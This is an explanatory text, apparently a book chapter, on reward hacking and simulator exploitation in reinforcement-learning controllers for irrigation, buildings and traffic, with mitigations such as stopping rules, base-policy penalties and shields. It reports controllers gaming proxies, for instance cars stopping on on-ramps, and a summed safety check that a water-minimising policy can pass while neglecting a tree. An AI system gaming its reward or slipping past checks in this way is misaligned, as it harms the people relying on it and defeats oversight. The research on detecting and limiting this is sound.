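Domain randomization changes the simulator's settings between training runs, so that a trick that depends on one setting stops working. Boitel and Zhang (2026) applied this to heating in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, varying 25 settings, including insulation, heat storage and the heat pump's characteristics. The policy was not given the settings, but it had a memory and could adjust to how a room responded.

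They compared its costs, which combined energy, discomfort and strain on the equipment, with those of three alternatives:

| Test | Constant thermostat setting | Policy trained in one simulator | Planner with a building model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one simulator's own zone | 70.4% cheaper | 8.7% dearer | not reported |
| One zone with different settings | 60.1% cheaper | 51.4% cheaper | 46.6% dearer |
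| Three connected zones | 67.9% cheaper | not reported | 14.5% dearer |

The randomized policy did 8.7% worse in the familiar zone, but its cost in the unfamiliar zone was about half its rival's. The planner had an exact model of the single zone, which is not available for any real building. Boitel and Zhang interpret the smaller gap in the three-zone building as a sign of robustness. The planner may also have been weaker there, because it controlled each zone separately even though heat flowed between them.

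All the tests were simulated, and every training zone followed the same equations. The method for choosing zones also gave more weight to zones where the current policy already did well, though a bonus for unusual zones partly offset this. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that under certain conditions, such as a finite set of simulators, the loss from randomized training grows more slowly than the length of the task. But randomization cannot correct an error that every simulator shares. If Ding had varied the four numbers in the soil formula, every version would still have been a straight line, and light watering would still have looked efficient.

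### Exploiting an error or merely suffering from one

Every simulator is inaccurate, so a policy can do somewhat worse in the field than in training without having exploited anything. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why some shortfall is normal. Suppose two irrigation plans are each worth 100 points, and a simulator misjudges each by 5 points, up or down at random. A designer who picks the higher score will expect 102.5 points on average and get 100. As with the twenty equally moist plots, the highest score tends to be one that error has raised. Muratore and colleagues call this overestimate simulation optimization bias, and it shrinks as training covers more simulated variations.

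In that example the designer loses nothing by trusting the simulator, because the plans are equally good. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reserves "exploitation" for cases where the simulator scores policy A above policy B but B does better in reality. A simulator that understates every score by 20% is inaccurate but harmless in this sense. One that is nearly always right can still reverse the ranking of the two policies the designer is choosing between.

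*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if a controller can vary its behaviour continuously, any simulator that ranks policies differently from reality contains such a reversal, unless either the simulator or reality gives every policy the same score. Limiting the controller to a short list of programmes protects less against a flawed simulator than against a bad reward. The guarantee that Skalse and colleagues proved for finite lists still holds for rewards, but the paper gives a counterexample showing that the same conditions do not guarantee that an imperfect simulator without reversals exists.

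Shorter planning does help. If each day's reward lies between 0 and 1, the simulator cannot cause a reversal larger than ε on both sides as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] ÷ 2

where δ is the largest difference between the simulator's probabilities for the next day and the true ones. Ding's training discounts future rewards at a rate equivalent to a horizon of 100 days. Ruling out reversals of more than 10 points out of 100 would require δ to be at most about 0.001. With a horizon of 10 days and a tolerance of 1 point out of 10, it could be about 0.012, or eleven times larger. These are worst-case limits, and few designers could measure δ.

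### Scoring the policy in a second model

A more practical test is to run both the new policy and the old controller in a second model that was not used in training. Suppose the old controller scores 60 and the new policy 80 in the training simulator. If they score 50 and 68 in the second model, the simulator overestimated both scores, but its ranking holds. If they score 62 and 45, the ranking reverses, and at least one of the models misrepresents something the new policy relies on.

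The second model needs different equations and, where possible, different data. Muratore and colleagues test each policy in simulators it did not train in, compare it with policies trained specifically for those simulators, and continue training until the estimated gap between them is small enough. This catches a policy that depends too closely on particular settings. However, all their simulators use the same equations and draw their settings from the same range, so the test would miss an error in the equations. DRLIC's safety check has the same weakness because it predicts the result of each command with the soil formula used to train the policy.

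For irrigation, the second model could be a crop model such as AquaCrop, which calculates soil water and crop growth together. Agreement between the two models would be reassuring but not conclusive, since both might omit the same process. Where the models disagree about a command, it is worth trying in the field. To settle the question about light watering, a grower could give two similar trees the same total amount of water, one in small nightly doses and the other all at once, and measure the soil water around both with probes that neither model used.

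## Limiting how far the controller optimises the proxy

Designers can use a second model to find errors in how a simulator represents the soil, but not to find a mismatch between the reward and the grower's purpose, because the controller pursues the same reward in both models. Designers often know that their proxy is imperfect but have nothing better to optimise. They can still limit how far the controller pursues it, for example by ending training early or keeping the controller close to behaviour that people already trust.

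### More capable controllers, lower true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens without such a limit. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks, trained controllers on each proxy and scored the results by the true reward.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
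| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost missing | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, a flying game | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
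| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the controller's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks achieved less true reward. With four of those five, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward collapsed at a threshold size.

Pan and colleagues also made controllers more capable in other ways. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, more testing gave the controller better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table lists that proxy as harmless because larger networks did no damage with it, so the count of five may be too low.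 The count also doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail, because they designed the proxies to be flawed.

The abrupt drops matter most to someone upgrading a controller. If a small network behaves well and a slightly larger one behaves slightly better, nobody can tell from that trend that the next size up will behave quite differently. The correlation between proxy and true reward was of little help either, because across 30 runs of each trained controller it usually remained positive, even where training had lowered the true reward. A positive correlation shows that the runs in which a controller scores higher on the proxy tend to be its better ones, but all of its runs can still be worse than a simpler controller's.

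### Why stopping a car can raise the average speed

The blocked on-ramps described earlier come from the version of this experiment that rewarded average speed instead of short journeys. Software drove a few cars among simulated human drivers. It received the position and speed of each of its cars and their neighbours, and set the acceleration of its own cars. Cars driven by smaller neural networks merged onto the motorway and slowed the other traffic slightly, while those driven by larger networks stopped on the ramp.

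An example with invented figures shows why this scores well. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres per second, or at 28 if another car merges in front of them. If that car merges, all 21 cars average 28. If it stops instead, the average is 20 × 30 ÷ 21, or 28.6, but its passengers never arrive. With only ten cars on the motorway, stopping would give an average of 27.3, so merging would score higher. Stopping scores higher only when the motorway is busy enough, so a designer who tests only in light traffic would miss the loophole.

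### Insulin dosing with a price on insulin

The insulin task uses a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the controller receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, and sets the next dose. Pan and colleagues trained it to minimise a medical risk index, then judged it by the cost of treatment, counting $1,350 for each emergency visit and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk index further but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose. An emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that in extra insulin for each visit they prevented.

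Whether this is a failure depends on the patient. Someone who can't afford the insulin may prefer the cheaper treatment, as Pan and colleagues argue, but many others would pay for the lower risk. The epidemic task raises the same difficulty. The larger network imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both illness and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes a political penalty for acting before people see a reason to.

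Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the insulin task, which brings it much closer to the failure a grower has to worry about. Their true reward is the patient's health, and their proxy also includes the cost of insulin, much as an irrigation score combines a moisture reading with a charge for water. A controller trained on this proxy saved insulin but let glucose move far outside the healthy range. Its true reward was −599,000, compared with −72,600 for the dosing policy it started from.

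### Why the true reward rises before it falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why some optimisation of a proxy helps but more of it does harm. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less, and treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never chooses at random. The proxy and the true reward each increase steadily in a particular direction across this solid, and the angle between the two directions measures how much they disagree. At zero degrees, they rank all policies identically.

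Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy. If the angle between this direction and the true reward's direction is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, until the policy reaches a face of the solid that contains all possible policies. From there the policy can only move along the face, and a move that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

A simplified map of the ten-plot field has ten coordinates, each giving the share of dry evenings on which one valve opens. If training starts with every valve opening on half of those evenings, the angle between score and crop health is about 80.5 degrees.

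| Stage of training | Sensor's valve opens | Each other valve opens | Score | Healthy plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Sensor's valve reaches its limit | 100% | 47% | 1.47 | 5.3 |
| Highest possible score | 100% | 0% | 1.90 | 1.0 |

In the first stage, watering the sensor's plot more often adds more to the crop than the other plots lose. Once that plot's valve opens every evening, the controller can raise its score only by closing the other nine valves, and gaining the final 0.43 points means losing more than four plots.

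Karwowski and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in 30,400 small simulated problems, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with an unrelated one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The drop was less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small, and less severe for agents that planned only a short way ahead. As with Pan's five in nine, the percentage depends on how the researchers built the proxies.

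### When to stop training

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping. The designer first chooses θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops before the first step for which

gain in proxy reward ÷ distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction

The length is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance when the policy moves directly in the proxy's direction. A step that gains much less than this is nearly perpendicular to that direction. The rule does not allow such a step because it would lower some possible true reward within θ degrees of the proxy.

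In the ten-plot field, the length is 1.92. The first stage gains 1.92 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.30. With θ at 80.5 degrees, the limit is 1.90, so training stops after the first stage with 5.3 healthy plots. If the designer had trusted the proxy too much and set θ at 5 degrees, the limit would have been 0.17, and training would have continued until only one plot was healthy.

The stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the size and type of problem. This loss occurs because the rule stops the controller as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would fall, even though continuing would at first lower only one of them and raise most of the others. In the ten-plot field, the rule can leave some plots unhealthy when all ten could have been healthy.

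Setting θ too low can remove the protection altogether, whereas the only harm from setting it too high is lower performance. Calculating how often a policy takes each action in each situation is also hard in large problems. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding the drop is essential.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues let training continue but charge the controller for departing from the base policy, the familiar behaviour under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. The controller maximises

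penalised score = proxy(π) − λ × √χ²

where λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

and χ² = the sum of (μ − μ₀)² ÷ μ₀ over all situations and actions.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the new policy, and proxy(π) is the average proxy reward it earns;
- μ is the share of time that the new policy spends in a given situation taking a given action, and μ₀ is the same share for the base policy;
- χ², the chi-squared distance, measures how far these shares differ overall;
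- r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy;
- σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy.

The formula gives a guarantee because it limits how much of a rise in the proxy can be false. Under the base policy, part of the proxy's variation follows the true reward. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − r²), which is λ. A new policy can raise the average of this remainder by reaching some situations more often than the base policy does. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that rise to λ × √χ², which is the amount the formula subtracts. If the penalised score is still higher than the base policy's score, the true reward must have risen. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within what the base policy sometimes does. If a new policy does something the base policy never does, μ₀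 is zero there and the distance becomes infinite.

Suppose a grower opens all ten valves on 88% of dry evenings and forgets on 10%. On the remaining 2%, she opens only the valve beside the sensor, to test it. The correlation between score and health is then 0.70, and λ is 0.236.

| Policy | Score | Penalty | Penalised score | Healthy plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grower's habit | 0.918 | 0 | 0.918 | 8.8 |
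| Only the sensor's plot, every evening | 1.900 | 1.653 | 0.247 | 1.0 |
| All plots, every evening | 1.000 | 0.087 | 0.913 | 10.0 |
| All plots on 95% of evenings, only the sensor's on 5% | 1.046 | 0.093 | 0.953 | 9.5 |

The last policy has the highest penalised score and does better than the grower. Before anyone inspects the field, the inequality guarantees at least 9.3 healthy plots. The policy also games the proxy on one evening in twenty, more often than the grower tested the valve. Watering everything every evening would be better for the crop but has a lower penalised score, so the method limits gaming without eliminating it.

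### Penalising situations as well as actions

A simpler penalty compares only the actions the two policies choose in each situation. The hotel controller's anchor does this by penalising differences in valve position. Developers of language models use a similar penalty when they train them on human feedback.

Small differences in action can add up. Suppose an orchard loses 0.16 inch of soil water a day, and the base policy replaces all of it. A policy that replaces 95% gives almost the same command every evening, but after 150 days without rain, the soil is 1.2 inches drier, about half the healthy range for Ding's almond trees. Laidlaw and colleagues show the same effect in the insulin task, where slightly smaller doses led to very different glucose levels.

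They also prove that no penalty on actions alone can give the guarantee, however the designer scales it. Their proof uses a case where the system can slip from a good state into a bad one and never return. If the daily chance of slipping is 1%, the good state lasts 100 days on average. Raising the chance to 2% hardly changes what the policy does on any one day, but it cuts that average to 50 days. A penalty based on the time spent in each state reflects this change.

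The choice of distance also matters. Language model developers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows with the logarithm of how much more often the new policy does something than the base policy. If the new policy does something 100 times as often, the logarithm is only 4.6, whereas the corresponding term in the chi-squared distance is 100. The chi-squared distance therefore penalises a rare behaviour much more heavily when training makes it common.

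Nobody can calculate all these shares exactly in a large simulation, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's situations from the base policy's. Its output estimates how many times more often the new policy reaches each situation than the base policy does, and training deducts an amount proportional to that ratio from the reward. They alternate between updating the second network and the policy.

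### Results in five simulations

The table gives the true reward that Laidlaw and colleagues measured in each simulation, as the median of five training runs. Higher numbers are better. Both penalties use the chi-squared distance.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, in thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
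| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin, in thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | not tested |

Without a penalty, every controller did worse than its base policy. Three of these simulations come from Pan and colleagues, so the collapse in the traffic and epidemic tasks partly replicates their result.

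In the traffic task, penalising actions alone achieved most of the improvement. In the epidemic and insulin tasks, only the penalty that also covered situations did better than the base policy. In the insulin task, it closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a controller trained on the true reward, but in the epidemic task it closed only 11%. The two penalties are the same for the language model because it handles each prompt as a separate case.

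These results use the best penalty strength for each simulation, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by checking the true reward. A designer who can't check the true reward has to rely on the formula for λ or guess. Guessing is less risky with the fuller penalty, because it worked across a fairly wide range of strengths.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the designer instead of the controller's old behaviour. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what she wants in those situations and weak evidence about any others. Their method assumes that

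chance of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × the intended value of the behaviour it produces in the design situations)

The factor β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that she intended each possible reward, given the one she wrote. If two possible rewards would have led to the same behaviour in every situation she considered, the written reward can't be used to tell which one she intended, and both remain possible. The controller then plans cautiously, choosing actions that do acceptably under all the remaining rewards.

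Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt to grass. Her design map has no lava, so her reward doesn't penalise driving over it. On a test map with lava, a robot that follows the reward literally drives through it. The cautious robot goes around, because a reward that penalises driving over lava would have produced the same route on the design map.

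Two sensors identify the terrain, and they always agree on the design map. On another test map, one sensor identifies some squares as a target and the other identifies them as grass. The written reward uses only one of the sensors, and the literal robot goes to the disputed squares. The cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors identify.

An irrigation controller might have a soil probe and a leaf thermometer. When the grower designed the reward, wet soil and cool leaves always occurred together, so rewarding either would have led to the same watering. She chose to reward a wet probe. Suppose the controller then finds that a short pulse of water wets the probe without reaching the roots. With 2 points for success and a penalty for water use, the two plans score as follows.

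| Plan | If she wants a wet probe | If she wants cool leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Short pulse at the probe | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Water the whole root zone | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A literal controller chooses the pulse, while one that guards against the worst case waters the root zone. The second choice depends on caution as well as uncertainty. If the controller gave "wet probe" a probability of 60% and simply averaged, the pulse would score 1.1 and the controller would still choose it.

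The method is limited to intentions that someone has made available to it. The leaf thermometer makes "cool leaves" a possible meaning of the reward. In the ten-plot field, no instrument covers the other nine plots, so the designer would have to add their health to the list of possible intentions, and by then she could correct the reward instead. Lavaland's harder versions partly relax this requirement. They have no ready-made indicator for lava, but the robot still avoids it using raw sensor data that look unlike anything on the design map.

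An exact answer is also impossible to compute for all but small problems, because it requires working out the best behaviour for every reward that the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use approximations. Caution can also do harm in irrigation, because a controller that avoids unfamiliar actions may water too little during a heatwave unlike anything in the design situations, when the trees need more.

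### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives a reward less weight in training when there are signs that it may be wrong. One sign is disagreement among several networks trained to predict future reward, which tends to be greatest in situations with little data. The other is disagreement among raters about the same action. The greater the disagreement, the less the reward counts.

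Singha compared the method with nine standard learning algorithms, in grid worlds and on two simulated walking robots. In the grid worlds, it reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6%. When Singha added noise of 10% to 30% to the ratings, the method's safety violations stayed near zero, while those of the other algorithms rose almost in proportion to the noise. The ratings came from three simulated annotators, so the noise may not resemble real human disagreement.

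Singha proves that training with these discounts still settles on a single solution. Whether that solution is good depends on the assumption that the reward is never far wrong where the networks agree with one another and the raters do too. The assumption fails in the ten-plot field. Raters who see only the moisture score would all give the dry field high marks, and after enough training the networks would also agree. The discount would then disappear where the grower needs it. Raters who walked through the field would agree with one another too, but they would give it low marks, and their inspection would protect the grower rather than the discount.

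### Can anyone find the limit in advance?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell beforehand at what point further optimisation will start to do harm. They write about general-purpose AI, not irrigation controllers, but much of their argument applies to any trained system. Training never produces exactly the behaviour the objective specifies, because networks have limited capacity, data are finite and the search for the best policy ends before finding it. The objective also never captures exactly what the developer wants. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, a developer can't tell a harmless one from one that becomes disastrous under strong optimisation. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise such systems.

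*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) supports the premise with a theoretical example. In it, a learned reward mixes what people really accept with an irrelevant feature that happened to please them in the training data. Optimising this reward can make acceptable outputs rarer, even though the reward looked predictive in training. The abrupt drops in Pan's experiments also support the premise, since nobody could have extrapolated them from smaller networks.

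Karwowski's stopping rule and Laidlaw's penalty set a limit before training begins, which seems to contradict Maier and colleagues. But each needs a number that relates the proxy to the true reward, θ for the rule and r for the penalty. They also give a safe place to stop, which may be well short of the point where harm begins, and that gap accounts for the lost 10% to 44%. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can measure θ or r. For a general-purpose system, that may be impossible because there is no agreed measure of what people want. A grower is better placed because she can count the healthy plots on ordinary evenings and compare the count with the score.

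Even the grower in the earlier example can set the wrong penalty. She opens only the sensor's valve on 2% of dry evenings. If she inspects the field on 30 dry evenings, there is a 55% chance that she never sees the result of watering only the sensor's plot. Score and health would then appear to correlate perfectly, and she would set the penalty to zero. If, according to the valve records, the base policy sometimes waters only the sensor's plot, the controller may do the same, and with no penalty it would do so every evening.

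### How the old policy limits the new one

All these methods favour familiar behaviour. Early stopping keeps the policy near its starting point, and Laidlaw's penalty keeps it near the base policy. Inverse reward design avoids situations that the designer never considered, and Singha's discount is largest where data are scarce. If the starting point is poor, a controller that has to stay near it can't improve much.

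The effect is easiest to calculate for Laidlaw's penalty. The table shows this penalty applied to four invented habits in the ten-plot field, with λ set by the formula.

| The grower's habit on dry evenings | Healthy plots before | Correlation r | Healthy plots after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All valves on 90%, none on 10% | 9.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| All on 88%, none on 10%, only the sensor's on 2% | 8.8 | 0.70 | 9.5 |
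| Each valve at random, half the time | 5.0 | 0.16 | about 5.2 |
| Only the sensor's valve, half the time | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the proxy correlates perfectly with crop health and the guarantee holds, but the controller saves only one plot because the grower never watered the others. The controller in the first row gets the best result, but it can never learn to water plots selectively, for instance after a shower that reached only half of the field. The third grower has tried every combination of valves, so the controller may use any of them. But her varied watering also shows that the score has little to do with the whole field, which makes the penalty so strong that the controller barely improves on chance.

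Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They prove that if the base policy is close to the best possible, a policy with a higher penalised score is also close to the best possible. They also construct cases in which some policy improves on the base in both proxy and true reward but none has a higher penalised score, so the method prevents harm without improving on the base. The small improvement in the epidemic task may have a similar cause, because the controller trained on the true reward did so much better that it probably behaved quite unlike the base policy.

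A better proxy allows a looser limit. If the third grower put a probe in every plot and awarded 2 points for each probe in range, watering any plot would raise the score by 1.9. Score and health would correlate perfectly even if the valves opened at random. The penalty would fall to zero, and the controller would learn to water all ten plots.

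## Checking each command before the actuator obeys it

A shield is a fixed check between the policy and the actuator that can alter or replace a command before a valve opens. Penalties, stopping rules and cautious planning shape what the controller learns, but they don't check each command it sends.

### Predict, compare, then pass, trim or replace

A shield predicts the effect of a command and checks whether it falls within fixed limits. If it does, the command passes. Otherwise the shield trims the command to an acceptable value or replaces it with one from a simpler controller.

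Suppose the soil under tree 1 in Ding's trial holds 4.80 inches of water, with 0.2 inch of evapotranspiration and no rain expected. Ding's soil formula predicts 4.65 inches the next evening without irrigation. The policy proposes 0.10 inch of irrigation, which would raise that to 4.68 inches, still below the stress line at 4.72. A shield that adjusts commands would increase the irrigation to 0.23 inch, the smallest amount that reaches the line. A shield that replaces commands would discard the proposal and let another controller choose the evening's irrigation.

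*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines trimming as choosing the safe command closest to the proposed one. That command can leave the soil exactly on the limit, with no allowance for error. Trimming also requires the designer to know which commands are safe in every state.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) distinguishes post-shields, which change the policy's choice, from pre-shields, which limit the policy to acceptable choices. Neither kind depends on the policy, so a grower can retrain the policy and keep the same shield.

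Because weather is uncertain, a shield may have to compare risks instead of single predictions. One rule in that paper passes a command if

δ × risk of the command ≤ lowest achievable risk

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.5, a command may carry up to twice the lowest achievable risk. If the best possible irrigation leaves a 2% chance of dry soil, commands with a risk of up to 4% pass. But if a heatwave raises the lowest achievable risk to 40%, commands with a risk of 80% pass too, so the rule is loosest when the crop is in most danger. The paper also uses an additive version. With an allowance of 2 percentage points, the limit in the heatwave would be 42%.

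### DRLIC's handover to a weather-based controller

DRLIC's safety check is a post-shield. When it predicts that the soil will be too dry, it replaces the controller's command with one from the weather-based scheme for that night only.

The check intervened on days 2 and 14 of the 15-day field trial. Ding links this to wind, which averaged 7.2 and 11.9 mph on those days and 2.8 mph on the others. Wind speed is an input to the policy but does not appear in the printed soil formula or in Ding's formula for evapotranspiration, so the unusual weather may have led the policy to propose too little water.

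The check's success in the season-long simulation is weak evidence that it would work in a real orchard. The simulator uses the same soil formula as the check, so in the simulation the check's predictions could be wrong only because of the weather.

Ding describes no test of the fallback's command. By the printed formula, tree 1 at the stress line loses 0.14 inch of soil water on a day with 0.16 inch of evapotranspiration, and 0.16 inch of irrigation restores only 0.05 inch. A fallback that replaced exactly the estimated evapotranspiration would leave the tree 0.09 inch below the line. The simulated season had no dry days, so the fallback presumably applied more than that, and Ding notes that such schemes normally add a safety margin. A designer should still check the fallback's command with the same prediction.

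Ding also counts overwatering as unsafe, but the printed test has only a lower limit.

### When a wet region hides a dry one

The printed test adds up the shortfalls of all the irrigation regions:

danger = sum over regions of (stress line − predicted soil water)

DRLIC hands over control when this figure exceeds a threshold. Ding doesn't give the threshold, but zero is the natural choice. A region above the line contributes a negative number, which can cancel another region's shortfall. If one region will be 0.5 inch above the line and another 0.4 inch below it, the sum is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the command for the dry region passes the check.

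More regions allow larger errors. Nine regions that are each 10% of the way up the healthy range would together hide a tenth region that is 90% of the way from the stress line to the wilting point.

A controller that minimized water use while passing this test could also neglect a tree. Suppose trees 1 and 2 will each be 0.10 inch short without irrigation. Eliminating both shortfalls takes 0.347 inch for tree 1 and 0.308 inch for tree 2, or 0.655 inch in total. But because an inch of irrigation raises the soil water more under tree 2, the least water that brings the sum to zero is 0.615 inch, all of it applied to tree 2. This uses 6% less water but leaves tree 1 dry.

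DRLIC's code may count every region above the line as zero, which would prevent the cancelling. Even if it doesn't, the flaw would have made little difference in the field trial, because both of DRLIC's trees stayed close to the line. It would matter more in a commercial orchard where the soil differs between regions.

The repair is to test each region separately and hand over region i if

predicted soil water in region i < stress line for region i + margin

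If each region is tested separately, only a dry region's valve needs to switch to the fallback, and the other regions keep their savings. On the two days when DRLIC's check intervened, its two trees together received as much water as the weather-based pair, which suggests that both switched.

### A language model without direct control of the valve

Mímir, the controller that scored best in the comparison with DRLIC, uses a language model but does not send its output straight to the valve. Liu and colleagues divide each day's decision into steps:

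1. The language model receives the soil water, field capacity, wilting point, crop stage and forecast, and proposes an amount of irrigation.
2. A water-balance model predicts the result, and the language model can revise its proposal, for up to three rounds.
3. Software draws up a list of amounts near the final proposal and adds two fixed options, no irrigation and a refill to the permitted maximum.
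4. It simulates 24 hours for each amount and picks the one with the fewest violations, using cost to break ties.
5. A last check, with a fallback, keeps the command within fixed bounds.

Mímir also stores lessons from earlier seasons as notes for the language model. These notes can influence future proposals, but they cannot change the soil model, the scoring rule or the bounds, so they can't loosen the check even if that would improve the score.

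Liu and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. Each row includes its own full-system result for comparison, because the tests used different portions of the data. The costs are control costs, as in the comparison with DRLIC.

| Part removed | Cost with it | Cost without it | Irrigation with it (mm) | Irrigation without it (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | 149.5 | 730.5 | 3.29 | 0.45 |
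| Execution check | 147.2 | 259.9 | not given | about the same |
| Revision of proposals | 109.1 | 180.5 | 2.47 | 3.19 |
| Notes from earlier seasons | 103.0 | 157.5 | 3.40 | 4.41 |

Without forward simulation, the system nearly stopped irrigating. According to Liu and colleagues, this was because the remaining parts could not anticipate soil-water deficits that develop later. Removing the execution check raised the cost by 77% but barely changed average irrigation, so the check probably matters on a few bad days. The published figures don't separate dry soil from drainage, so they can't show what went wrong on those days.

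The upper bound on irrigation in the last step is

limit = field capacity − present soil water − expected useful rain

or zero if that is negative. In the example where Mímir decides not to irrigate soil with only 15% of its available water left, any amount from 0 to 52.1 mm passes. The limit prevents overwatering only, and Liu and colleagues state that it does not guarantee against a water deficit.

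### Rate limits and demotion in a hotel

Some shields need no prediction. In the hotel system that Ali and colleagues describe, a valve may move at most 10 percentage points from the last command it carried out in each five-minute cycle, whichever controller sent that command. A closed valve therefore needs at least 50 minutes to open fully. Another rule makes the valve hold its position for three cycles and ignores changes smaller than 2 points. Training cannot adjust any of these rules.

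A rate limit stops sudden swings and gives people time to react, but it does not restrict where the valve ends up. A policy that saves energy by closing a valve can take it from 60% open to shut in half an hour without breaking the limit. The same limit also slows the recovery if the room overheats. Ali and colleagues report that the limit "barely engages" in shadow mode, so there is little evidence yet of what it adds.

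The system also decides which units the policy may control. A unit can move from shadow mode to active control after at least five hours if its predicted rate of comfort violations is below 40%, or if an operator promotes it. It returns to shadow mode automatically when the measured rate reaches 60%. Basing the return on measurements is sensible because a policy that exploits prediction errors could otherwise keep control of the unit.

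But the threshold is lenient, since a room could be uncomfortable 59% of the time without triggering demotion. A lower threshold might demote units for faults they already had, because one unit's simulated discomfort rate was 57.4% under the old control system. Comparing each unit with its own record under the old system would allow a tighter test.

### Constraints in the DeepMind cooling trials

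The best field evidence for this kind of checking comes from two commercial sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. Their controller, BCOOLER, ran the chilled-water plants at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

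BCOOLER's reward was the negative of the energy used. Switching the plant off would have maximized it, so the occupants' comfort depended entirely on the constraints. BCOOLER had 59 constraints on commands, such as a permitted range of water temperatures, and 24 on later sensor readings.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 commands that met the first set. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the constrained readings over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER discarded a command if, for any reading with an upper limit,

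average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions > limit

Suppose the limit on the water temperature is 45 °F and the networks' average prediction is 44.6 °F. If the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.3 °F, the total is 44.9 °F and BCOOLER keeps the command. If the networks disagree more and the standard deviation is 0.6 °F, the total is 45.2 °F and BCOOLER discards the command. It usually chose the remaining command with the lowest predicted energy use, with a similar allowance for disagreement, and 5% of the time it tried a promising alternative.

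The building management system then ran its own safety checks and could modify the command. If BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance, or found no acceptable command, control returned automatically to Trane's rule-based controller. Someone at Trane then had to switch BCOOLER back on. DRLIC's policy, by contrast, resumes the next night, so it can repeat a mistake that nobody has investigated.

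The prediction step needed a lot of work. Trane's controller had rarely varied some of its settings, so networks trained on its records often predicted the same outcome for every proposed command. Luo and colleagues wrote a few dozen tests of known relationships, such as how energy use should change when one chiller runs instead of two. They also cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and trained on BCOOLER's own, more varied data.

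Writing the constraints was difficult too. Building managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they struggled to list every rule in advance. Some rules conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted command, and others forbade things the old controller did routinely. Some sensors used different units from the limits that applied to them.

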